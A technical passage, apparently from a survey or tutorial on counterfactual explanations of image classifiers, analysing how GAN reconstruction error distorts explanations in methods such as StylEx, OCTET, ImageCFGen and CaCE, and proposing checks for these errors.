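If a reconstruction shift comes from lost content, one remedy is to include the classifier in the inversion. Image distances give a lost lesion no more weight than an equally faint change in the background. An additional term can penalize a reconstruction to which the classifier responds differently:

$$\text{loss} = d(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda\, d_f(x,\hat{x})$$

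Here d is a distance between the images, d_f is a distance between the classifier's responses to them, and λ sets the balance between the two. StylEx applies a term like d_f while training the generator. OCTET, a later method for driving scenes, keeps the generator fixed and applies the term when searching for the latent code.

### StylEx: training the generator with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains an encoder, a StyleGAN2 generator and a discriminator together. For each training image:

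1. The encoder computes a code, E(x).
2. StylEx appends the classifier's output for the original image to this code.
3. Linear maps turn the combined vector into the channel scales that make up StyleSpace.
4. The generator makes the reconstruction from these scales, and the classifier scores it.

Write **f**(x) for the classifier's probabilities for all classes, of which f(x) is one. The reconstruction is then x̂ = G(E(x), **f**(x)), and the training loss is

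$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \underbrace{\|x-\hat{x}\|_1 + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\hat{x}) + \|E(x)-E(\hat{x})\|_1}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbf{f}(\hat{x})\,\|\,\mathbf{f}(x)\big)}_{\text{classifier loss}}$$

The first term is the usual GAN loss, and the second is a regularizer from StyleGAN2. With two classes, the classifier loss is

$$f(\hat{x})\log\frac{f(\hat{x})}{f(x)} + \big(1-f(\hat{x})\big)\log\frac{1-f(\hat{x})}{1-f(x)}$$

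The classifier loss is zero only when the two scores agree, but it ignores the decision threshold. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a loss of 0.144, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48, which changes the predicted class, gives a loss of only 0.003. The average loss can therefore be low even when many borderline images change class, so the no-edit test is still necessary.

In their medical version of StylEx, Lang and colleagues weighted the reconstruction and classifier losses at 0.1 each. Most of their classifiers also predicted age or sex, and the classifier loss included those outputs so that the generator would preserve possible confounders. They say the loss also matches the classifier's internal activations, but the formula they print compares only its outputs.

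*Explaining in Style* tested the effect of including the classifier by training a version of StylEx without it. StylEx explains a classifier by changing individual StyleSpace coordinates, called attributes. The table gives the share of 1,000 random images whose predicted class changed after edits to at most ten attributes.

| Classifier | Trained without the classifier | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
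| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The retinal classifier detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Without information from the classifier, every generated retina came out "healthy", so no edit could produce the disease. On faces, leaving this information out made almost no difference. *Explaining in Style* attributes the contrast to the size of the relevant features. An ordinary GAN already generates hair and glasses, but it can miss small, local signs of disease. This resource-intensive training may therefore add little for a face classifier, but a lesion classifier could be impossible to explain without it.

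The experiment removed the classifier loss and the appended classifier output together, so it does not show which of them helped. They could work differently. The loss trains the encoder and generator to preserve whatever the classifier responds to. The appended output gives the generator the target score, even if the encoder has lost the evidence for it. To separate the effects, one could train four versions of the model, with neither addition, with each alone and with both.

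A less demanding test, which needs only the trained model, is to keep E(x) from a diseased retina, replace the appended score with that of a healthy one, and decode. If the new image scores as healthy, the appended number largely determines the score, and a matching score is weak evidence of what the encoder retained.

The table also measures whether edits work, which is different from whether reconstructions preserve the classifier's decision. A generator could change every image's class on demand and still produce many unedited reconstructions that the classifier labels differently from the originals.

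### OCTET: matching the classifier's features

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains a classifier that predicts from a street photograph whether a car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The generator, BlobGAN, composes each scene from 40 ellipses, or blobs, with adjustable positions, shapes and styles. Many of the blobs each correspond to a single object, such as the car in front, so a counterfactual can move a car as well as change its appearance.

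They first trained an encoder for 150,000 steps to recover the codes of generated images. They then trained it for another 150,000 steps on real and generated images with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_2\big(x,G(E(x))\big) + \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,G(E(x))\big) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_2\big(h,E(G(h))\big) + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_2\big(a(x),a(G(E(x)))\big)$$

where h is the known code of a generated image and a(x) is the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer. The encoder supplies the starting point for a separate optimization on each photograph:

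$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,G(z)\big) + \mathcal{L}_2\big(x,G(z)\big) + \mathcal{L}_2\big(a(x),a(G(z))\big) + \mathcal{L}_2\big(z,E(x)\big)$$

Apart from the third term, this is an ordinary hybrid of encoder and optimization.

Matching features is stricter than matching scores. Many different sets of features lead to the same decision, and Zemni and colleagues wanted to preserve the ones that led to it in the original. Suppose the classifier averages a(x) over all positions to get a vector ā(x) and then applies a linear layer with weights v. With f as a logit, the reconstruction shift satisfies

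$$|f(\hat{x})-f(x)| = \big|v\cdot\big(\bar{a}(\hat{x})-\bar{a}(x)\big)\big| \le \|v\|\,\|\bar{a}(\hat{x})-\bar{a}(x)\|$$

If the features match exactly, the score does too. But the loss weights all features equally, including those with little influence on the decision. A small remaining error can still change the class if it lies along v.

Zemni and colleagues removed the terms of the per-image loss one at a time. (They print LPIPS multiplied by 100. Lower FID and LPIPS are better.)

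| Per-image loss | FID | LPIPS | Decision preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 53.3 | 42.3 | 91.3% |
| Without classifier features | 54.4 | 41.5 | 73.0% |
| Without LPIPS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 92.8% |
| Without pixel distance | 57.0 | 42.7 | 91.4% |
| Without distance from the encoder's code | 52.0 | 41.8 | 91.3% |

Without the classifier features, the share of images whose predicted class changed rose from 8.7% to 27.0%, while FID hardly changed and LPIPS improved slightly. Choosing between these two inversions by LPIPS would therefore have favored the one that changed three times as many decisions. Removing the LPIPS term moved the reconstructions much further from the originals by that measure, but preserved the classifier's decisions at least as well.

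The full method's FID and LPIPS match the values Zemni and colleagues report elsewhere for 1,000 validation images. If decision preservation was measured on the same images, its 95% interval is 89 to 93% with the feature term and 70 to 76% without it. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise to 92.8% could be.

The encoder alone shows the same mismatch:

| Encoder | LPIPS | Pixel distance | Decision preservation |
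|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage of training | 57.2 | 0.230 | 63.1% |
| After both stages, without classifier features | 54.8 | 0.176 | 61.4% |
| After both stages, with classifier features | 54.6 | 0.175 | 71.5% |

The second stage of training lowered the pixel distance by almost a quarter whether or not the loss included the classifier, but it improved decision preservation only when the classifier was included. Researchers should therefore choose an inversion method for counterfactuals based on the classifier's responses as well as image distances.

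Decision preservation also doesn't capture every reconstruction error. Without the term that keeps the code near the encoder's prediction, it stayed at 91.3%, but some objects disappeared from the reconstructions, especially grey cars that blended into the road. If such a car did not affect the original decision, losing it may leave the score unchanged, but the counterfactual search can no longer test what would happen if that car moved closer.

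A reconstruction can preserve the classifier's decision and still look different from the original. Zemni and colleagues say that inversion is the main reason their counterfactuals sometimes differ from the originals in many places. The search for the counterfactual added little to the LPIPS distance. When they started from generated images, which need no inversion, the changes were satisfactorily sparse.

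### What each design can repair

OCTET can reduce only the search error, so a road sign that its generator cannot produce will still be missing. StylEx also changes the generator, so it can extend the range of images the generator can produce. A better search through the unchanged generator would probably not have been enough to fix the retinal images that all came out looking healthy.

This broader repair ties the generator to one classifier. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) criticizes StylEx for needing a new GAN for each classifier and for finding a limited range of attributes. Lang and colleagues took eight days to train one on four of Google's TPUv3 chips. They also say that StyleGAN works well on standardized images, such as chest X-rays, but can do poorly on ordinary clinical photographs, whose backgrounds and camera angles vary.

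Zemni and colleagues trained their generator for 17 days on one graphics card, but they could reuse it for another classifier of the same kind of scene, because only the encoder's second stage and the per-image optimization depend on the classifier. A counterfactual takes about 28 seconds per image in a batch of 16, and inversion accounts for 85% of that time. Both methods also need gradients through the classifier, so they can't be used on a classifier that is available only through an online service.

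### Successors to StylEx and OCTET

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) applies StylEx's two additions to a diffusion autoencoder, in which an encoder's code guides a diffusion model. It appends the classifier's score to the code and adds the same KL term to the training loss. Accuracy on the reconstructions was 99.5% for a classifier of perceived gender, and 100% and 95% for two classifiers that distinguish drug-treated from untreated cells.

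Bourou and colleagues compared DiffEx with GCD, which uses a similar latent space but does not include the classifier in training. GCD found no explanation for either set of cell images. This resembles the result for StylEx on retinas, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier loss helps, because DiffEx and GCD also search for edits differently. Bourou and colleagues suspect that GCD failed because it learns its direction from a single image.

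*Looking in the mirror* extends feature matching to the counterfactuals. Its generator has a reconstruction loss for real images and an L2 loss that penalizes differences between the features of a generated counterfactual and the features it was generated from. In OCTET, the feature term applies only to the unedited reconstruction, and the counterfactual search has a separate loss.

### The hidden-signal objection

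The generator can reduce the classifier loss without restoring the lesion, by adding an imperceptible pattern that raises the classifier's score to its original value. Decision preservation would then look excellent, even though the reconstruction no longer contains the evidence for the decision.

Such a pattern could be extremely faint. In the linear example with two features, reconstruction lowered the logit by 1.5, and the gradient had a length of 5. Suppose a real classifier has the same gradient length and its image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. To first order, the smallest change that restores the lost logit is

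$$\delta = 1.5\,\frac{\nabla f(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|^2}, \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{1.5}{5} = 0.3$$

Over 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, this averages about 0.0008 per value, or a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. A pattern like this could add as little as 0.0000006 to the mean squared error, so the image terms in the loss would barely penalize it.

CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss requires that translating an image to another class and back recovers the original. Chu and colleagues found that CycleGAN meets this requirement partly by hiding information in the translated image (*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, 2017). The survey *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes their argument that such training resembles the production of adversarial examples. A classifier loss could similarly allow a model to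 preserve the classifier's output by hiding information in the reconstruction.

Generative models do not reliably prevent adversarial effects in counterfactuals either. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) took edited images that the classifier under study assigned to the target class and checked them with other classifiers. The other classifiers agreed on well below half of the images for most of the classifiers studied, and on about 70% for the only adversarially robust one. The paper concludes that many of the images were adversarial examples.

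The paper does not treat this as a flaw in the counterfactual method, because showing users that imperceptible changes can fool a classifier gives them a good reason to trust it less. That defence works for an edit, which is supposed to reveal what the classifier responds to, but not for the reconstruction, where a hidden pattern would conceal evidence lost before the edit began.

The risk probably differs between the two designs. StylEx adjusts the generator's weights with gradients from the classifier throughout training, so the generator has many opportunities to learn such a pattern. OCTET can adjust only the blobs, and it has to match a whole layer of features. These constraints make a hidden pattern harder to produce but don't rule it out, because adversarial changes can alter internal features as well as final scores.

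High accuracy on reconstructions does not show that they are free of adversarial artifacts that could alter the classifier's decisions either, though Bourou and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. The classifier that classified the images was also part of the training loss, so such artifacts would also have raised the accuracy.

### Checks with a second classifier

The most direct check on the classifier term uses a second classifier for the same task that was not used in the inversion. The check measures decision preservation with both classifiers on reconstructions made with and without the term. If the term restores visible evidence, preservation should usually rise for both. If preservation rises only for the classifier in the loss, a hidden pattern is a likely cause.

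Neither outcome is conclusive, because the first classifier may use real evidence that the second ignores, and adversarial patterns made for one network sometimes work on another. Using a second classifier with a different architecture, preferably an adversarially robust one, makes such transfer less likely.

In OCTET's ablation, the feature term raised preservation by 18.3 points, but this was measured on the same classifier that supplied the features. Testing a second driving classifier would show how much of that gain reflects recovered content. The closest evidence comes from faces, where the pSp encoder's recognition loss also improved identity similarity as measured by a second network. The loss must have restored something that both networks could detect, so the whole gain is unlikely to come from a pattern specific to the first network. However, two face recognition networks may share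 weaknesses, and the result may not carry over to lesions or road scenes.

*Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) proposes training a second classifier on real images of one class and counterfactual images of the other, then comparing its accuracy with the original classifier's on a common test set. Reconstructions could be tested in a similar way, by training a new classifier on them with the original labels and testing it on real photographs. If the reconstructions had replaced the evidence with a hidden pattern, the new classifier would learn the pattern and do badly on photographs that lack it. Blur in the reconstructions could also lower its accuracy, so reconstructions made without the classifier term are needed for comparison.

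This test would not detect a StylEx generator replacing the patient's lesion with a typical one, because the new classifier would learn a real sign of disease and perform well. Comparing the lesion's location and shape in each original and its reconstruction would reveal the error.

A quicker check is to apply mild blur or image compression to both the original and the reconstruction. If their scores matched beforehand and only the reconstruction's score then drops sharply, that score probably depended on a fragile pattern. A stable score is weaker evidence that it didn't depend on an adversarial pattern, since some of these patterns survive blur and compression.

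### What human readers can establish

People can check whether the visible evidence is there, though they cannot see a hidden pattern. The studies so far have used edited images. In *Explaining in Style*, people saw a pair of examples of an attribute and picked which of two animations showed the same attribute. They were right 92 to 98% of the time across four classifiers. A different group described attributes in their own words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the top attribute for perceived age. Neither group saw attributes of the retinal classifier, for which training with the classifier mattered most.

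Lang and colleagues showed medical attributes to specialists, who recognized several known signs, including the spokes of a cortical cataract and an enlarged heart. Imperceptible changes could not have produced those images. But one expert in each field had selected the attributes beforehand, partly for visual clarity and physiological plausibility. This selection would tend to remove attributes that worked through imperceptible changes, so the specialists' recognition of the rest does not show how common such attributes were. Lang and colleagues also report attributes that the experts could not explain.

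Zemni and colleagues used a classifier with a known flaw, which was that cars on the left side of the road could affect its decision about turning right. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and half of them also saw OCTET's counterfactuals. All 40 then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images. Those who had seen counterfactuals were right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the control group. The left side was mentioned by 65% of those who had seen counterfactuals and by nobody in the control group.

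The counterfactuals must therefore have contained visible information about the flaw. The study did not test OCTET without the feature term, so it does not show whether that term helped people find the flaw. It also does not show that the reconstructions preserved the evidence in each original, because a useful edit can start from an imperfect reconstruction.

In a more specific test, specialists would mark signs of disease on originals and unedited reconstructions in random order, without knowing which are which. If the classifier's score stays the same but the specialists no longer find the lesion, the matching score is misleading. For cells, software can take some of these measurements. Bourou and colleagues used the measurement program CellProfiler on real images to confirm that a drug changed the area occupied by the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell. Running the same measurement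 on the reconstructions would show whether they preserve that difference, without relying on any classifier.

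## Choosing the comparison image: the original or its reconstruction

Some reconstruction shift remains even when the inversion includes the classifier. OCTET's reconstructions still changed class in 8.7% of cases. To report what an edit did to the score, a researcher has to compare the edited image with something, and there are three possible comparisons:

| Comparison | Quantity | Question it answers |
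|---|---|---|
| Edited image and original | f(x′) − f(x) | How differently does the classifier score the photograph and the picture presented as its counterfactual? |
| Edited image and reconstruction | f(x′) − f(x̂) | How much does the edit change the score of the photograph as the generator redraws it? |
| Two generated images | f(G(z, 1)) − f(G(z, 0)), with z drawn at random | How much does a feature change the score, on average, among images the generator makes? |

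The last row involves no real image. The generator takes a concept such as glasses as a separate input, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

The total change, f(x′) − f(x), is the right quantity for checking whether the two pictures a reader sees belong to different classes, but it includes both the reconstruction shift and the edit effect.

### What ImageCFGen, AttFind and Gifsplanation compare

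Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, chose the reconstruction deliberately. Their method, ImageCFGen, tests whether a classifier is biased with respect to an attribute of a face, such as pale skin. It uses a causal graph of the attributes, so that a change to one attribute also changes those that depend on it. An encoder infers a code from the photograph x and its attributes a, and the generator makes two images from that code:

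$$\hat{x} = G\big(E(x,a),\,a\big), \qquad x' = G\big(E(x,a),\,a'\big)$$

Dash and colleagues say they compare x′ with x̂ because reconstruction is imperfect. Fine-tuning the encoder and using a better generator reduced the mean squared error of their reconstructions from 0.177 to 0.103, but visible flaws remained.

Write ŷ and y′ for the classes assigned to the reconstruction and the counterfactual, with 1 for "attractive". The bias measure is

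$$\text{bias} = P(\hat{y}=0,\,y'=1) - P(\hat{y}=1,\,y'=0)$$

Adding P(ŷ = 1, y′ = 1) to both terms shows that this equals P(y′ = 1) − P(ŷ = 1). If the study had used the original's class y instead, the result would have been

$$P(y'=1) - P(y=1) = \text{bias} + \big[P(\hat{y}=1) - P(y=1)\big]$$

The extra term is the change in the share of positive labels that reconstruction alone causes. Suppose the classifier labels 50% of photographs attractive but only 45% of their reconstructions. An attribute that the classifier ignores would then appear to have a bias of −0.05. Dash and colleagues treat a bias above 5% as significant.

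They sampled 10,000 test photographs and, for each edit, left out those that already had the attribute. Giving people black hair and pale skin changed 18% of the labels, and 94% of those changes were towards "attractive", for a bias of 0.158. The bias was 0.164 with brown hair and pale skin, and 0.041 with brown hair alone. Brightening the image changed even more labels, 19.2%, but about equally in both directions, for a bias of −0.001. The share of changed labels is therefore weak evidence of bias unless most changes go the same way.

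The published description of AttFind, StylEx's procedure for finding attributes, is less clear about which image is used for comparison. AttFind takes images that the classifier does not assign to class y, changes one StyleSpace coordinate at a time in each direction, and records the change in the score for y. *Explaining in Style* defines this change as the score of the altered image minus the score of x, where x is an image from the set. Read literally, this definition compares the altered image with the original.

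The available code compares the altered image with the reconstruction. CAMP-eXplain-AI's *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) reimplements StylEx for chest X-rays, and its coordinate search follows a notebook that the StylEx researchers released. The search decodes the unedited latent code, scores the result, and subtracts that score from the score after each change. A comment in the code labels this baseline the "logit for original image", although the function never receives the original image. In the reproduction study *[Re] Explaining in Style* (2022), van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues ran AttFind on 250 latent codes, with the classifier and generator as the only other inputs, and found the same top attributes for perceived age as the original StylEx paper.

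Using the originals would have affected AttFind's search. Suppose reconstruction raises the logit for class y by 0.3 in every image. The ranking of coordinates by average effect would stay the same, because all the averages would rise equally. But AttFind discards any coordinate that raises the logit both when it is increased and when it is decreased, since its effect is inconsistent. It would therefore discard a useful coordinate with effects of +0.2 and −0.2, because these would appear as +0.5 and +0.1. AttFind also removes an image from the search once a single coordinate has raised its logit by more than a set threshold, and the shift from reconstruction would count towards that threshold.

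*Explaining in Style* reported a starting probability of 17% for one face, but in their reproduction van de Geijn and colleagues obtained 39% with both their own classifier and the one in the released notebook. They do not explain the gap. One score may have come from the photograph and the other from its reconstruction, or the scores may have come from different versions of the model. Stating which image produced each reported score would remove the ambiguity.

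The same choice arises for maps of changed pixels. Gifsplanation compares every shifted image with the unshifted reconstruction, at λ = 0, and keeps the largest absolute difference at each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_\lambda \big|x'_{\lambda,ij} - \hat{x}_{ij}\big|$$

Ribs that the autoencoder lost are therefore absent from both images and do not appear in the map. Latent-CF's maps, which compare the counterfactual with the original, would mark the missing ribs as changes. Cohen and colleagues also tried three other ways of making a map, all of which use only decoded images. However, they write that a shifted image should score higher than the original, f(x′) > f(x). Reconstruction lowered the score of positive X-rays by 0.12 on average, so a small shift in the right direction can raise the score above the reconstruction's without exceeding the original's.

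### CaCE: an experiment with known effects

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, tested two of the three comparisons against true effects. The causal concept effect is the average score when a concept is present minus the average score when it is absent, with everything else unchanged:

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

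The *do* means that someone sets the concept, instead of selecting images that happen to have it. Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could do this exactly, by making each image again with only the concept changed. They then trained a VAE whose decoder receives the class label and the concept label along with the latent code, and estimated the effect in two ways:

1. Generated pairs (Dec-CaCE): draw a random code, decode it once with the concept and once without, and subtract the scores.
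2. Original against generated (EncDec-CaCE): encode a real image, decode it with the concept label flipped, and compare the score with that of the real image. The order of subtraction depends on the image, so that the result is always the score with the concept minus the score without it.

One example shows a celebrity wearing eyeglasses. The classifier gives "woman" a probability of 0.88 for the photograph and 0.40 for the generated version without glasses, so the estimated effect is 0.48. Without a score for the unedited reconstruction, we cannot tell how much of the 0.48 comes from removing the glasses.

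Three datasets had known effects. In BARS, each image contains one bar, whose direction is the class and whose colour is the concept. In COCO-Miniplaces, the classifier distinguishes bathrooms from showers, and the concept is an object pasted at a fixed place in the scene. In Colored-MNIST, the class is a digit and the concept is its colour. The bias column gives, for each of the two classes, the percentage of images that have the concept.

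| Dataset | Bias | True effect | Generated pairs | Original against generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS | 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | 98/2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| | 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| | 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 60/40 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| | 95/5 | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| | 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| | 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| Colored-MNIST | Strongest | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
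| | Weakest | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.062 |

The generated pairs were close to the truth throughout. On BARS and COCO-Miniplaces with strong bias, comparing the original with a generated image gave only about half the true effect. On Colored-MNIST, both estimates were within 0.005 of the truth at all seven levels of bias. (The scale there is different, because the measure averages absolute changes over ten classes and cannot exceed 0.2.)

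Goyal and colleagues note that the generated pairs did better on BARS but do not explain why. Reconstruction error is an obvious possible cause, because the generated pairs are free of it. Another possibility is that information about the concept leaked into the latent code.

### How much bias a constant shift causes

Suppose reconstruction changes every score by the same amount d, and adding the concept to a reconstruction raises its score by e. For an image that has the concept, the edit removes it, and the comparison with the original gives

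$$f(x) - f(x') = f(x) - \big(f(x) + d - e\big) = e - d$$

For an image without the concept, the edit adds it, and the comparison gives

$$f(x') - f(x) = \big(f(x) + d + e\big) - f(x) = e + d$$

If a share p of the images has the concept, the average is

$$p(e-d) + (1-p)(e+d) = e + (1-2p)\,d$$

The bias is therefore (1 − 2p)d. With p = 0.8 and d = −0.12, it is (−0.6)(−0.12) = +0.072, so a concept that the classifier ignores would appear to raise the score by 0.072. The bias disappears when half the images have the concept and equals the full shift, d, when none do. ImageCFGen tests an attribute only on people who lack it, so if it had used the originals, its results would have been biased by the full shift.

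A balanced sample protects against a constant shift only. If the shift is d₁ for images with the concept and d₀ for those without it, the bias is

$$(1-p)\,d_0 - p\,d_1$$

The X-ray classifiers had average shifts of −0.12 for positive images and −0.04 for negative images. If half the sample were positive, and a concept occurred in every positive image and no negative one, the bias would be 0.5 × (−0.04) − 0.5 × (−0.12) = +0.04.

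These formulas also apply to a check that Goyal and colleagues propose. They give each image a meaningless label with probability 0.5 and verify that the label's estimated effect is near zero. On Colored-MNIST it was 0.003. For a signed score, a constant reconstruction shift cancels only when this probability is 0.5, so the check could not detect such a shift. If 90% of the images had the meaningless label, a shift of −0.12 would produce an apparent effect of +0.096.

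### Reconstruction error or leakage?

If the two classes are equally large, half the images at 99/1 have the concept, so a constant shift would cancel and could not explain why the estimates were halved. Shifts that differ between images with and without the concept could lower the estimate, but only if reconstruction raised the scores of images with it or lowered the scores of those without it. Both changes are limited because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

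Write m₁ and m₀ for the average scores of real images with and without the concept. Then d₁ is at most 1 − m₁, and d₀ is at least −m₀, so for p = 0.5

$$\frac{d_0 - d_1}{2} \;\ge\; -\frac{1 - (m_1 - m_0)}{2}$$

Goyal and colleagues report the difference m₁ − m₀ as one of their baselines. On COCO-Miniplaces at 99/1 it was 0.841, so reconstruction shift can account for at most 0.08 of the 0.349 shortfall. On BARS at 99/1 it was 1.00, so reconstruction shift can account for almost none of the 0.28 shortfall. On BARS at 99/50, where about three quarters of the images have the concept, a similar calculation gives a limit of 0.23 of the 0.35 shortfall. These limits assume that the baseline and the estimate used the same test images.

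Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the edit. Flipping the concept label changed the score too little when the code came from a real image, although the same decoder responded correctly to random codes. On BARS, comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction instead of the original would have given an effect of at most about 0.30, which would not have corrected the estimate.

The code is supposed to record everything about the image except the concept, which the decoder receives separately. Leakage occurs when the code records the concept too. If the code for a red bar includes its colour, the decoder gets conflicting inputs when the label changes to green, and may produce a colour that the classifier still scores as partly red. Goyal and colleagues say that their method relies on the VAE keeping the concept out of the code, and that this assumption cannot be tested statistically.

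The class label also nearly determines the concept when 99% of a class has it, but the generated pairs used the same label and were accurate. Leakage could explain the gap only if the codes of real images also lay in regions that random draws seldom reach. Otherwise, random codes would contain colour information too, and the generated pairs would also understate the effect.

One could test this directly by training a small classifier, within each class, to predict the concept from the latent code. If the classifier does better than always guessing the more common value, the code contains information about the concept. Scoring the unedited reconstructions would measure the remaining part, the reconstruction shift. Neither test requires a dataset with known effects.

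The results for celebrity faces seem to favour the original, but the reference value used to judge them may contain a reconstruction shift of its own. With hair colour as the concept and a bias of 99/1, comparing original with generated images gave 0.513 and comparing generated pairs gave 0.585, against a reference value of 0.523. The true effect was not available, so Goyal and colleagues obtained the reference by changing the hair with another GAN, StarGAN, and comparing the result with the original photograph. The first estimate may therefore be closer to the reference because both contain similar errors.

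### A fairness audit with two groups

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether removing glasses affects a face classifier's score equally in groups A and B. Members of group B wear large head coverings more often, so their photographs reconstruct worse. In this invented example, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit effect, f(x′) − f(x̂) | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Reconstruction shift, f(x̂) − f(x) | −0.02 | −0.12 |
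| Total change, f(x′) − f(x) | −0.12 | −0.22 |

An auditor who compares the edited images with the originals will report that removing glasses lowers the score by 0.10 more for group B than for group A, but that disparity comes entirely from the generator. The same comparison can also hide a real disparity. If the edit changes the score by −0.10 for group A and −0.20 for group B, and reconstruction shifts it by −0.12 and −0.02, both groups will show a total change of −0.22. A larger sample would not help, because the errors are systematic.

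Comparing with the reconstruction removes the false disparity here, but it can leave a smaller one if the auditor measures the effect in probabilities. Suppose the reconstructions score 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and the edit lowers the logit by 0.5 in both. The probability falls by 0.09 in group A and by 0.12 in group B, because the same change in logit changes a probability more the closer it is to 0.5. The auditor should therefore compare the groups in logits as well.

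### What the reconstruction baseline leaves unexplained

Comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction explains the classifier's decision on the reconstruction, which may differ from its decision on the original. In the earlier example of a disease classifier, reconstruction alone changed the classifier's output from positive to negative, so the edit effect cannot explain why the original was classified as positive.

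A reconstruction can get the same score as the original but lead to a different explanation. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a score of 0.9 if it detects an opacity in either lung, and 0.1 if it detects none. The original has an opacity in each lung, and the reconstruction loses the left one. The reconstruction still scores 0.9, so the shift is zero. Removing the right opacity from the reconstruction lowers the score to 0.1, an edit effect of −0.8. Removing it from the original would leave the score at 0.9, because the left opacity would still be there.

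For small changes, a second-order expansion gives the size of this error. Write h = x′ − x̂ for the edit in pixels, r for the residual, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The effect of the edit on the original minus its effect on the reconstruction is

$$\big[f(x+h)-f(x)\big] - \big[f(\hat{x}+h)-f(\hat{x})\big] \approx r^\top H h$$

The error is zero if the classifier f is linear. It can be large if f combines the lost detail with the edited feature, as it does with the two opacities. Decision preservation does not measure this error, since that statistic depends only on the unedited images.

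The limitation also applies to attempts to reduce a classifier's bias. Dash and colleagues retrained their classifier with a penalty on the difference between its logits for the reconstruction and for the counterfactual. The bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. But the penalty and the bias measure both use generated images, so the experiment does not establish that skin tone affects the classifier as little in real photographs.

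### Dropping the images that changed class

One possible solution is to keep only the images whose reconstruction has the same predicted class as the original. Every remaining counterfactual then starts from the class predicted for the original image. But this filter selects images by their classifier scores, which changes the sample.

Discarding images whose class changes on reconstruction removes borderline images disproportionately. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are near the classifier's threshold, and an edit changes the class of 80% of those and 10% of the other 800. Across the full set, the edit changes 240 decisions, or 24%. If reconstruction alone had changed the class of 35% of the borderline images and 1% of the others, the filter would keep 130 borderline images and 792 others. At the same rates, the edit would change about 183 of those 922 decisions, or 20%. The classifier would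 seem less sensitive to the edited feature than it is. If borderline images are more common in one group, the understatement would be greater for that group.

The filter can also create a mean reconstruction shift where there was none. For example, if positive images score 0.55 and reconstruction raises half of them to 0.65 and lowers the other half to 0.45, the mean shift is zero. The filter drops the images whose reconstructions score 0.45, leaving only those at 0.65, with a mean shift of +0.10. A counterfactual search starting from these reconstructions would have to lower the score more to cross the threshold than one starting from the originals.

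The explanations that remain after filtering can still be wrong, as the case of the two opacities shows. It is safer to report results for all images and for the filtered set side by side, with the number of images dropped from each class and group. An image whose class changed on reconstruction can be listed as one whose original decision this inversion cannot explain.

Dash and colleagues made a different kind of selection, leaving out photographs that already had an attribute. This restricts the result to people without the attribute, but the selection does not depend on how reconstruction affected the score.

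### Using only generated images

Using random codes avoids the encoder, so there is no reconstruction shift and no information from a real image can leak into the code. The researcher can also generate balanced samples of combinations that are rare in the data, such as an object in a class where only 1% of images contain it. In the CaCE experiments, the estimates from generated pairs differed from the true values by at most 0.05 on BARS and 0.061 on COCO-Miniplaces.

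The main drawback of using generated pairs is that there is no real image to explain. A doctor who wants to know why a classifier flagged one patient cannot use an average over generated X-rays. Goyal and colleagues point out that researchers also cannot use generated pairs to study a particular set of images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

The average also depends on what the generator draws. The church generator described earlier often omits people, so generated churches would be of little use for measuring how people affect a classifier's score. Goyal and colleagues warn that a VAE trained on images of streets where bicycles and cars occur together may add cars when used to add a bicycle. The estimated effect of the bicycle would then include the effect of the cars. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction does not remove this error either, because the edit introduces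 it.

How a program draws its latent codes can narrow the sample further. When set to use generated X-rays, the script released by CAMP-eXplain-AI draws uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, whereas StyleGAN is normally trained on Gaussian ones. The uniform numbers are never negative, so unless the generator was trained on them too, it might produce only part of its usual range of images.

A study of real images can still use generated pairs to check the encoder. If an edit has a much weaker effect on reconstructions than on images from random codes, the encoded codes may contain information that counteracts the edit. In the BARS results, the effect was 0.59 with random codes and at most about 0.30 with encoded ones, which would have raised this suspicion even if the true effect were unknown. The two sets of images can also differ in content, so the researcher should first match them on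 known attributes such as class and pose.

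## Adding the lost detail back to the edited image

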